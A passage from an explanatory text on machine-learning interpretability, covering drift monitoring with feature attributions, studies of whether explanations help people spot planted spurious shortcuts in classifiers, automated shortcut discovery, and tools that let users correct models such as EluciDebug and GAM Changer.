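An operator can compare predictions with outcomes only once the outcomes are known, which often takes time. A lender may wait years to learn who repays. Many monitoring tools therefore compare new inputs or outputs with old ones. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing new explanations of the model's predictions with old ones instead. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) develops the method further and tests it against more alternatives.

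The procedure works as follows.

1. Train the model f as usual, and set aside some data from the same period.
2. Compute feature attributions, such as SHAP values, for every case in the data set aside. Each case now has a list of numbers, one for each feature.
3. Compute the attributions for new cases in the same way. This requires the inputs and the model but no outcomes.
4. Mark the old lists 0 and the new ones 1, and train a second model g, the detector, to tell them apart.
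5. Test the detector on lists it has not seen. If its AUC is near 0.5, it cannot distinguish old from new, and the model is using its features much as before. A higher AUC indicates a shift.
6. If there is a shift, look at which features the detector relies on.

In symbols, the fourth step chooses the detector that minimises

Σ ℓ( g(S(f, x)), aₓ )

where S(f, x) is the list of attributions for the case x, aₓ is 0 for an old case and 1 for a new one, and ℓ is a penalty for wrong answers. When the detector is a logistic regression, the last step consists of reading its weights.

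### Three shifts in a simple model

Suppose the model f = x₁ + x₂ also receives a third input, x₃, but ignores it. The inputs are independent and have bell-shaped distributions with a mean of zero. The variance of x₁ is 1, the variance of x₂ is 4, and the true outcome is exactly x₁ + x₂. The SHAP values for the three inputs are then x₁, x₂ and 0.

If x₃ now increases by one for everybody, a monitor that watches the inputs raises an alarm. The attributions do not change, because the credit for x₃ is zero whatever its value. The outputs and errors do not change either, so the alarm is false. Mougan and colleagues found the same thing with 50,000 simulated cases and a more complicated model. The result depends on x₃ being independent of the other inputs, because some versions of SHAP give credit to an unused feature if it is correlated with one that the model uses.

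In the next case, x₁ and x₂ swap variances. The sum still has a mean of zero and a variance of 5, so monitoring the outputs doesn't reveal the swap. But in the attributions, the typical credit for x₁ doubles and the typical credit for x₂ halves.

A logistic regression can't detect this shift. It uses a weighted sum of the attributions, and every weighted sum is symmetric around zero both before and after the swap, so the AUC stays at 0.5. To find the shift, the detector must be able to respond to the size of an attribution regardless of its sign, as decision trees can. The published version of this example swaps the features' ranges instead, moving x₁ from [0, 1] to [1, 2] and x₂ from [1, 2] to [0, 1]. This changes the average attributions, which a logistic regression can detect.

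In the final case, the inputs stay the same but the true outcome becomes x₁ − x₂. The model's error is now 2x₂, and its average squared error rises from 0 to 4 × 4 = 16. Predicting zero for everyone would give an average of only 5. The attributions cannot change, however, because they depend on the model and its inputs, and both are the same as before.

| Change | Input monitor | Output monitor | Attribution monitor | Average squared error |
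|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ rises by one | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | 0, as before |
| x₁ and x₂ swap variances | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm, with a suitable detector | 0, as before |
| Outcome becomes x₁ − x₂ | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Rises to 16 |

The only change that makes the model less accurate is the one that no monitor detects. The examples are extreme because this model is exactly right until the relation changes, whereas a real model is usually less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Even so, an attribution alarm means that the model is using its features differently, which may or may not make it less accurate.

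Mougan and colleagues state that their method cannot detect concept drift. To detect it, an operator needs either new outcomes paired with their inputs or outside knowledge, such as news that doctors have adopted a new treatment. In the last example, the overall distribution of outcomes is the same before and after the change, so a chart of outcomes alone would not show it.

If labelled data do arrive, attributions become useful again. Mougan Navarro trained one model on outcomes generated by x₁² × x₂ and another on outcomes generated by x₁ × x₂². The inputs, outcomes and predictions had indistinguishable distributions, but the SHAP values differed. With labels, an operator could also find the problem by measuring the old model's errors, but comparing the SHAP values also indicates which feature's relation to the outcome has changed.

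### Tests against simpler monitors

The method did best when the relation between two inputs changed. Mougan and colleagues trained a model to predict the product of two independent features, then gave the features a correlation of 0.2. A standard statistical test detected no difference between the old and new data when applied to each feature separately, but a very clear difference when applied to the SHAP values. In an ideal model of this kind, each feature's SHAP value is half the product of the two features, and the average product rises from 0 to 0.2 when the correlation appears.

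In a similar experiment, Mougan Navarro increased the correlation gradually and measured how closely each monitor's reading followed it, where 1 means a perfect linear relation. The attribution detector scored 0.99. Two monitors of the model's outputs scored 0.97 and 0.96, so the attribution detector's advantage was mostly over monitors of the inputs. A classifier trained on the inputs scored only 0.18. If that classifier was a logistic regression, like the attribution detector, a low score is expected, because a weighted sum of two features cannot separate datasets that differ only in how those features are correlated. The attribution detector had an advantage because the model had already multiplied the features together.

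The advantage disappeared with real data. A model that predicted income from American census records was trained on data that excluded one ethnic group. The researchers then added that group to the new data in growing proportions. The attribution detector's output had a correlation of 0.98 with the group's share of the data. The standard test on the inputs, which does not use the model, had a correlation of 0.99. A method that tracks the ranking of features by importance did much worse, with correlations of 0.37 for one kind of model and 0.81 for another.

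The method's inventor ran these tests, which measure how steadily a reading rises as a planted shift grows. An operator would rather know how often an alarm precedes a real loss of accuracy and how often it is false, and the correlation doesn't measure either. It is also unclear what reading should count as an alarm. When people from the new group made up half of the new data, the detector's AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.625, depending on the kinds of model and detector used. Such shifts hardly changed the reading for decision trees with only one or two levels. That could mean that the shifts affect a simple model less, but it also means that a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another.

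The better reason to monitor attributions is that they can show which predictions to check. Mougan Navarro trained an income model on Californians from 2014 and applied it to people in other states and Puerto Rico in 2018. The detector's readings were closest to normal for California and furthest from normal for Puerto Rico, where it relied most on place of birth. An analyst might therefore check the model's predictions for people born outside the mainland. But the diagnosis can be unstable. For a task about commuting times, the 2023 paper reports the largest shift in Puerto Rico, with citizenship as the main feature, while the thesis reports it in Kansas and attributes it to place of birth, race and working hours.

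### Attributing a loss of accuracy to features

A change in a model's feature attributions does not by itself explain why the model has got worse. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* that an important feature may shift without reducing performance if the model is robust to the shift. They add that attribution methods can be unreliable on unfamiliar data. Commercial monitoring services from Amazon and Google nevertheless treat changing attributions as a possible sign of declining performance.

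Their own method uses optimal transport to pair new cases with old ones, keeping the total distance between partners as small as possible. Each old case serves as a guess at what its new partner would have looked like before the shift. The method then changes some of the new case's features to its old partner's values and runs the model on the result. It repeats this for different sets of features and averages the effects with the Shapley formula.

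Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂, a new case is (4, 2), and the old case paired with it is (1, 2). The output rises from 3 to 6, and the method attributes the whole increase to x₁ because x₂ did not change. Ordinary SHAP values would instead divide up the new output of 6, giving four points to x₁ and two to x₂ if both features average zero. The full method divides up the change in an estimate of the model's loss in the same way, so an engineer can learn, for instance, that specks on one part of a camera lens account for most of the estimated increase in loss.

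Since the method uses no new outcomes, its estimate of the loss depends on assumptions. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can estimate performance without outcomes if any kind of shift is possible. Estimation becomes feasible if, for example, P(y | x), the relation between the inputs and the outcome, has stayed the same. If that relation has changed, the method could attribute the loss to the wrong feature or find no problem. The researchers report that the method outperformed several alternatives on images, sound and tabular data, using artificial shifts that imitate faults such as failing hardware.

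Other researchers trace a shift to its origin using a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities influence which. In principle, this can separate a change in one quantity from its effects on others. Decker and colleagues object that the method requires complete knowledge of how the data arise, which operators rarely have.

An operator who does have outcomes can remove the suspected features, retrain on the old data and see how much of the decline goes away, as Yang and colleagues did with the diagnosis codes. The neural network's AUC had fallen by 0.204 with the codes and fell by only 0.045 without them. The logistic regression's fell by about 0.08 either way. The same clerical change explained most of one model's decline and almost none of the other's, so a list of shifted features is not enough to predict the damage. Somebody must also suspect the codes before running the experiment, and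 an attribution monitor might help with that. After the switch, the old codes would be missing for every new patient, and a detector could easily learn to tell the two periods apart by those features' attributions.

The right repair depends on the cause. Retraining makes sense if a treatment has changed patients' prospects. If a sensor has broken, Decker and colleagues note, retraining will not solve the problem, and someone should replace the sensor.

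### What an operator needs to see

A doctor can't easily notice drift from an explanation for one patient. After the coding change, a local explanation might have shown no contribution from diabetes, which would look normal for a patient without diabetes. The fault becomes visible when that contribution disappears for everyone in the same month. Drift therefore calls for an aggregate explanation that compares how the model uses its features across many old and new cases. It should go to the people who run the system, who can also find out whether the hospital has changed its codes, bought a clinic or replaced a laboratory test.

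The operator has to repeat the explanation, since even a perfect account of the model at launch describes only how it handled the data of that time. The operator should also check a regular sample of outcomes, because the relationship between inputs and outcomes can change (concept drift). A sample of 100 cases can be enough. If a model used to be right 90% of the time, the standard error of its accuracy in 100 new cases is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or three percentage points, so a fall to 80% would usually stand out. For a rare condition such as sepsis, a model could be right 95% of the time by never raising an alert, so the operator would need many more cases and would have to count the missed patients separately.

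## Whether people notice a fault when they see an explanation

Explanations help with wrong objectives, missing features and drift only if the people who read them notice what is wrong. The doctors who questioned the asthma rule already knew that asthma was dangerous. Researchers can test whether people notice a fault without such knowledge by planting a shortcut. They put a mark on the training images of one class, check that the model relies on the mark, and see whether people can tell this from the explanations.

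Whether people notice a fault depends heavily on what they know beforehand. They confirm a fault when they use an explanation to check an existing suspicion, for instance that a model relies on a hospital's tag, and discover one when the explanation is what first makes them suspect it.

### Wolves, huskies and a horse

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a test with people in the paper that introduced LIME. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies, choosing the photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier got eight right, but it mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photographs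 with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students discovered the shortcut with the help of the explanations. But the conditions were favourable, since both errors pointed towards the snow, and 12 students had worked out the shortcut without any explanation. Without a control group, we can't tell how many more would have thought of it on a second look. The students also never judged a sound classifier, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations helped them tell good classifiers from bad ones or just made them more suspicious.

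In another well-known success, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that a classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark. They used a feature attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output and works backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's credit among the neurons that fed it, until every pixel has a share. The resulting heatmaps highlighted the watermark on horse photographs. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, say that audits of this kind have repeatedly uncovered hidden failures in accurate models. They also mention a pneumonia model that relied on marks specific to each hospital's X-rays.

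Such cases show that people can discover shortcuts, but not how often they do, because an auditor who overlooks a shortcut has nothing to publish. Delzer and Bender also point out that many heatmaps look sensible even when a model relies on a shortcut, since not every image contains it. If 2% of images contain the shortcut, someone who looks at 20 heatmaps chosen at random has a 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33% chance of seeing an image with it, and would need to look at about 150 for a 95% chance.

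### Planted tags, stripes and blurs

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who is given a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays without being told that it relies on a hospital tag. To see whether explanations would help her, they trained models on three tasks: estimating a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knees, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

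They checked that each model had learned its shortcut with a spurious score. Let j be the class that had the signal in training. The score is

P( model predicts j once the image has the signal | model did not predict j without it )

For example, if the model assigns none of 200 hand X-rays to the pre-puberty class, but assigns 180 of them to that class after the tag is added to each, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

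They then compared explanations from the two kinds of model, using three measures.

- The known-signal measure takes a spurious model and an image that contains the signal. It records how closely the explanation resembles an ideal one that highlights the signal and nothing else.
- The cause-for-concern measure takes images without the signal and compares a spurious model's explanations with a normal model's. If they are very similar, an engineer who sees only ordinary images has nothing to notice.
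- The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on images that contain the signal. If the explanations are very similar, the normal model will also appear to rely on it.

To compare heatmaps, the researchers used a standard index of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for hand X-rays. Three of the four attribution methods behaved alike. The exception was guided backpropagation, which ignores negative contributions as it works backwards through the network.

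| Measure | Tag: three methods | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: three methods | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag fairly well when it was there, but not the blur. Guided backpropagation highlighted the tag best but was also the most prone to false alarms about it.

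There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero et al., 2022) applied the same measures to artificial heatmaps in a toy task. Heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, compared with 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. The cause-for-concern figures are also hard to interpret. For three methods the similarity was weak, so the heatmaps of spurious and normal models did differ on ordinary images. But an engineer with only one model has nothing to compare it with, and a heatmap of an untagged image has no tag to highlight.

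Adebayo and colleagues also tested a method called TCAV, which measures a model's reliance on a concept that the user chooses. The user collects images that contain the concept, such as a hospital tag. A linear classifier learns to separate the model's internal states for these images from its states for others, which gives a direction v for the concept. The model's sensitivity to the concept is then

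S = ∇h(a) · v

where a is the internal state for an image and h(a) is the score of the class in question. S is positive if moving the state a little way towards the concept raises that score.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers tested only the concepts a radiologist would think of, such as the finger joints and the wrist, they found no statistically significant difference between spurious and normal models. TCAV would therefore not have revealed the tag to an engineer who didn't think of testing for it.

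The last kind of explanation lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. When a spurious model is given a tagged X-ray, the list contains more tagged images, which a person could notice. But such lists are commonly checked by seeing whether their images belong to the same class as the image being explained. Spurious models did better on this check than normal ones, and the researchers warn that the check could give false confidence in a faulty model.

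### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge models that classify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers explicitly warned one group about possible spurious signals, but not the other. Participants saw a model's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

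| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the spurious models. With a warning, only TCAV did, and it was effective only for visible signals.

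Among people who had received no warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating of spurious models from 4 to 3, and the researchers report these differences as statistically significant. The influential training images may just have raised general doubt, because the normal model's rating was also 3. With heatmaps and TCAV, participants rated the normal model higher than the spurious one, as they should. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a person can lower a rating without having worked out what is wrong, which an engineer would need to know to repair the model.

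Adebayo and colleagues argue that explanations have mostly revealed shortcuts that somebody already suspected. Their advice to users assumes such a suspicion. With a heatmap, the user must pick an image that contains the suspected signal and ask about the class it goes with. With TCAV, the user must name the signal, and with influential training images, the user must again start from an image that contains it. The students who were shown the wolves and huskies had received no warning, but the photographs and the errors gave them much of the information these methods require.

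### A readable model and an unusual apartment

Perhaps heatmaps are poor explanations, and people would notice more faults if they could read the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments where 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

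In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw the same apartments. Most of them also saw a model's predictions, which were identical for everyone, and only the presentation of the model varied. It used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. For each apartment, these participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

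People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they were no better at noticing when a prediction was wrong. They were also no more inclined than others to follow the model on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped them. People who could see the weights, whether of two features or eight, were less likely than those who couldn't to correct the predictions for the odd apartments.

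Information overload seems to be the reason. When the researchers added a note about an apartment's unusual layout, the difference between readable and hidden models almost disappeared. In another experiment, participants gave their own estimate before seeing the model, and those with a readable model corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Making their own estimate may have let them notice the extra bathrooms before the weights took up their attention. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices.

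The participants were laypeople judging single predictions, whereas an expert would review a whole model before use. The mistake was also in the output for a strange input, not in a rule that a reader could have spotted among the weights. Still, the note about unusual apartments worked much as the warning did for TCAV users, in that people caught the problem once someone had told them where to look.

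### Heatmaps that highlight what stands out

Even someone who notices a highlighted watermark may draw the wrong conclusion. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the networks could use it to help tell the animals apart. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks.

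The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on images like those in their training set but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The researchers then applied five attribution methods to test images with and without a watermark, and divided the average credit per pixel in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. The ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, even for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. In a comparison of the first two versions, whether the watermark had been a shortcut explained at most 3% of the variation.

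The heatmaps resembled the output of an edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all. They also depended on how the computer stored colours. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that dark pixels had high numbers instead of low ones, the pictures looked the same, but some methods rated the watermark as less important than its surroundings.

The heatmap in the horse example might therefore have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had ignored it. The classifier may well have used the watermark, but the heatmap alone is weak evidence that it did.

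But the heatmaps may have been partly right to highlight the watermarks. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the images had one, so watermarks did influence their outputs. Clark and colleagues add that a network may use a watermark's pixels to subtract the mark from the picture behind it, which is useful and not a fault. A heatmap could accurately show either kind of influence and still mislead a person who took it as a sign of a shortcut. The study tested only one type of network, used the attribution methods' default settings, and had no human participants.

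### Letting a program do the noticing

A program might find what people overlook in explanations. Cardozo and colleagues trained 200 models on simple images of shapes, 100 with a planted shortcut and 100 without. They then trained a second classifier, the detector, to identify which kind of model a single explanation came from. They tested the detector on explanations from models not used in its training, where guessing would be right half the time.

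With heatmaps, the detector was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of images, depending on the shortcut, and at least 98.7% of the time on the other. On the second set, it succeeded even with images that came from unrelated classes and did not contain the shortcut, so the heatmaps contained evidence that a person would miss.

The researchers trained a separate detector for each shortcut, on examples from 70 models that had it and 70 that did not, so the paper overstates the result when it presents this as detecting unknown shortcuts. The engineer with the knee X-rays could not build such a detector, because she has only one model and does not know that tags are the problem. If she knew enough to build one, she could run a simpler test instead.

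A method called SpRAy requires less of its user. It makes heatmaps for many images and groups similar ones, so that each group may represent a different way of reaching a decision. The user still has to work out what each group means, but doesn't have to go through the heatmaps one at a time. In Delzer and Bender's example, half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset are red, and the heatmaps fall into two groups, one for zeros that the model recognises by colour and one for those it recognises by shape. But Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy performed poorly with complex features and with very rare groups. In most of their datasets, the smallest group had 8 of the 800 training images.

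Two recent systems describe the suspected shortcuts in words. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, mainly in ones that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small test that a computer can run, such as whether the second sentence contains "never".
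2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label, provided that the association also appears in a separate part of the data.
3. The program checks whether the classifier gives that label too often when the pattern is present and the label is wrong.
4. Another language model edits the text to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and the program measures the change in the classifier's output:

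Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

If removing "never" lowers the probability of "contradiction" from 0.80 to 0.65, Δp is −0.15. A pattern counts as a shortcut the classifier uses if its average Δp is clearly negative.

Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, the model BERT used nine and the model RoBERTa used six. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when this pattern was present, yet neither model used it. The last step is necessary because a person who saw only the statistics would have wrongly concluded that both models did.

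The test of discovery is less convincing because the program found patterns that researchers had already described for this dataset, and the language model that proposed them may have read about them. The program also cannot propose shortcuts, such as a writing style or a topic, that can't be written as a short computer test. Because the edits can remove several patterns at once, Δp may overstate the effect of any one of them.

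A person still has to decide whether a pattern is a fault. The program confirmed that toxicity classifiers used ten patterns in a dataset of online comments. Most were mentions of religious, ethnic or other identities, which should not make a comment toxic. But one was derogatory language, which is a good reason to call a comment toxic.

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) do something similar for sound. Their program silences short segments of a recording to find which ones matter to the classifier, and keeps the most important tenth. Six audio-language models describe the sounds in those segments. Another language model summarises the descriptions of 30 recordings per class as a few concepts, and the program keeps those on which at least three of the six models agree.

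The researchers trained classifiers on recordings in which a target sound always occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Four of the five classifiers learned to rely on the other sound, and the lists clearly showed this for three of them. The car classifier's list contained "male speech", and the liquid classifier's list contained "speaking". The fourth classifier recognised birds by the wind, which appeared in its list only as "continuous sound".

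A person is supposed to audit what the program proposes, but the researchers knew which words to look for. For applause, the classifier with the shortcut had "laughter" and "applause", while the one without it had "beep", "applause", "crowd noise" and "explosion". An outsider who had only these lists might well pick the wrong classifier as the faulty one. The odd words had harmless causes, including music that the program had cut off abruptly and clapping that the audio models misclassified as an explosion.

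### Which faults explanations can confirm and which they can discover

An explanation can confirm that a model uses a feature if the feature is visible and the user can name it and has examples that contain it. Hospital tags and stripes meet these conditions. A heatmap should not be the only evidence, because it may highlight a tag that the model ignores. A user who can name the feature often does not need an explanation to confirm a suspicion, because they can test it more directly by adding or removing the feature and running the model again. The spurious score does this for images, and the last step of UNMASK does it for text.

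Explanations could contribute most by helping people discover faults, but there is much less evidence that they do this. The shortcuts that people have discovered were conspicuous, common in the cases they looked at, and obviously irrelevant to anyone who knew the subject, like snow behind a wolf or "Posting" in a message about religion. People are unlikely to discover that a system relies on a blurred background, a mark on one image in fifty, or a feature that sounds like a reasonable basis for the decision. A program given the evidence can also fail to draw the right conclusion from it, as the AuditBench auditor did.

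A short list of named patterns drawn from many cases is more promising for discovering faults than a heatmap of one case, because "male speech" is easier to question than a bright patch on a chart. Neither the text study nor the audio study measured whether readers who know the subject pick out the real shortcut. An experiment like the one with 200 participants could measure this by showing such readers lists from faulty and sound models without warning them what to look for.

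## Users may want to correct the system

Someone who notices a fault in a system may have no way to repair it. The doctors who objected to the asthma rule could tell the developers, but a person whose feed fills up with unwanted videos can only use the controls the feed offers. User control is the ability to change a system's future behaviour on purpose. Overriding a single output, such as by skipping a video or moving an email to another folder, is different because the system may make the same mistake again.

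Users can notice the problem more easily here than with hospital tags or proxy labels, because people are usually the best judges of what they want to watch. It is harder to work out what led the system to the wrong output.

### From an unwanted output to a better instruction

Weld and Bansal note that many systems infer people's preferences from their behavior, and they expect this to become more common as robots enter the home. They argue for explanation in four steps.

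1. The system infers a user's preferences from the user's actions.
2. Some inferences are wrong, because the same action can have several motives.
3. A user who knows which inference led to an unwanted output can give an instruction that corrects it.
4. The system follows the instruction.

Suppose a woman buys a fishing rod for her brother, and her feed starts showing her fishing videos. The feed scores each video by adding a weight for its topic and a weight for its length, and the purchase has raised the weight for fishing from 0 to 6. She presses "not interested" on a short fishing video. The click doesn't show whether she disliked the topic or the length, so the feed lowers both weights by 1. After six such clicks, the weight for fishing is back to 0, but the weight for short videos has fallen by 6, and she sees fewer of the short comedy clips she enjoys.

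If the feed had displayed the reason for the fishing videos, her purchase of the rod, she could have set it to ignore that purchase. This would have removed the fishing videos at once and left the comedy alone. But the explanation has to be faithful. If the videos actually came from her brother's use of her tablet, ignoring the purchase would not remove them.

### Explaining corrections back to the system

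In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested this idea on email. They imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants her colleague Bob's messages to go to her sports folder if they mention hockey and to her project folder if they concern work. If she moves one of his hockey messages to the sports folder, the program may learn that everything from Bob belongs there. In explanatory debugging, the program shows Alice the words it based its choice on, and she corrects them.

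Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorts messages with a naive Bayes classifier. It scores each folder c for a message d by multiplying the folder's share of the training messages by the probability of each word in the message:

Pr(c | d) ∝ Pr(c) × Πₙ Pr(wₙ | c)^fₙ

Here fₙ is the number of times the word wₙ occurs in the message. The probability of a word is

Pr(wₙ | c) = (pₙ + Fₙ) / (Σp + ΣF)

where Fₙ counts the word's occurrences in the folder's training messages. The term pₙ adds some imaginary occurrences, normally one, so that a word missing from the folder does not get a probability of zero. EluciDebug draws each probability as a bar. When a user drags a bar upwards, the program increases pₙ.

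Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 40 times in the hockey messages, and "goalie" accounts for two of those occurrences. The probability of "goalie" is (1 + 2) / (10 + 40) = 0.06. If a user drags the bar until pₙ is 11, the probability becomes (11 + 2) / (20 + 40) ≈ 0.22. If the training data then doubled, so that "goalie" occurred four times among 80, the probability would fall to (11 + 4) / (20 + 80) = 0.15, and the user's correction would gradually lose its effect. EluciDebug prevents this by doubling the imaginary occurrences as well, which gives (22 + 4) / (40 + 80) ≈ 0.22. Kulesza and colleagues did this because a study of learning thermostats had found that people stop giving a device feedback when it seems to have no effect.

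The program also has an unlimited undo button, and small arrows show which predictions each correction has changed. Users can add or remove words as well as adjust them.

In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that sorted messages about hockey and baseball. The classifier started with five labelled messages on each sport. Forty participants used EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, and could only label messages. The table gives the averages. F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines the share of messages in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging in the folder that reach it.

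| Measure | Explanations and word controls | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 gain per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| Final F1, small set of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1, all words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score on a test of understanding (maximum 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

Each action improved the classifier about twice as much when people could correct the words. But when the researchers later retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, those from the group without explanations did better, because that group had labelled almost four times as many messages. Explanations are therefore most useful when a user has little patience or few examples, as Alice might if Bob doesn't send her enough email before the hockey season ends.

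The 52% difference in understanding is less impressive than it looks. During the test, participants who had used EluciDebug had a chart of the important words, like the one in the program, and the others did not. Nearly all of the difference came from questions about words. Both groups did badly on questions about the effect of folder size, averaging 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8.

EluciDebug also gave people explanations and new controls together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The correct answer for each message was fixed in advance as the newsgroup it came from. Alice's wishes might change from week to week, and there would be no predetermined answers to check the system against.

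### Redrawing a model's curves

Experts can make larger corrections if they can edit the model itself. The additive models described earlier allow this, because changing one feature's curve leaves the others unchanged. Wang and colleagues used GAM Changer, a program they had built, to remove the asthma effect from the pneumonia model.

The user selects part of a curve and chooses a tool. One tool draws a straight line between two points, another levels a stretch to match its left or right end, and another deletes a feature's effect. The monotonicity tool finds the smallest change that makes the selected stretch rise (or fall) throughout, giving more weight to ranges with more patients. Suppose three neighbouring temperature ranges have risk scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, with 10 patients in the middle range and 30 in the last. The tool replaces the last two scores with their weighted average,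 (10 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.4) / 40 = 0.425, so the risk no longer dips.

A physician on the team used these tools on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis. The model gave children with a temperature of about 96°F a higher risk than those at 95°F. There was no physiological reason for this, so the physician replaced the peak with a straight line. The physician also removed several small dips in risk at high temperatures, because a very ill child whose temperature fell in one might not trigger an alert.

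The program shows what else an edit affects, including details that an overall accuracy score would not reveal. When the team raised the predicted pneumonia risk of patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients, overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004. Among the 28 patients in the affected range, however, the edited model misclassified two more survivors as likely to die. The program also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, who tend to live longer.

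Seven data scientists who already built additive models at work tried GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment. They gave it an average of 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use and 7 for enjoyment. They disagreed about what to edit. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt, and five participants found this plausible, since such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one of them to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another participant would not have raised them without consulting finance experts.

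The researchers measured whether people liked the program and left its effect on real decisions to future work. One participant worried that anybody could now add any relationship they wanted. This matters more for loans than for feeds, because the person who redraws a lending curve is not the one harmed if the new curve is wrong.

### When the explanation is not the model

Editing a curve in GAM Changer changes the model directly, because the curve is part of the model. With a post-hoc explanation, somebody has to translate any edit into a change in the original model. Weld and Bansal doubt that there is a general method for doing this, because many different complex models can have the same simple explanation, so the step from model to explanation cannot in general be reversed.

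For example, suppose a feed scores a video by multiplying a user's interest in its topic, x₁, by its popularity, x₂. For a video with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the score is 6, and the best linear description of the model nearby is

3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6

The user doesn't want the feed to take this interest into account, so she edits the explanation to 2x₂, which keeps the score of 6 but no longer depends on x₁. At least two new models fit the edited explanation:

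A = 2x₂

B = x₁x₂ − 3x₁ + 6

Both models give this video a score of 6, and near it both have the linear description 2x₂. But for a video with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 5, which originally scored 20, model A gives 10 and model B gives 14. The user's interest never affects model A's score, whereas it affects model B's score unless the video's popularity is 3. The edit does not determine which model she gets, and she probably does not know that there is a choice.

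Weld and Bansal expect correction methods to work for particular kinds of model. One example is the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, which retrains the original network to ignore inputs that an expert has marked. Developers can also change the training data, as Movva and colleagues did when they reversed votes against refusals. Both methods require retraining, which is hardly practical each time a user dislikes a video.

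### A chatbot's picture of its user

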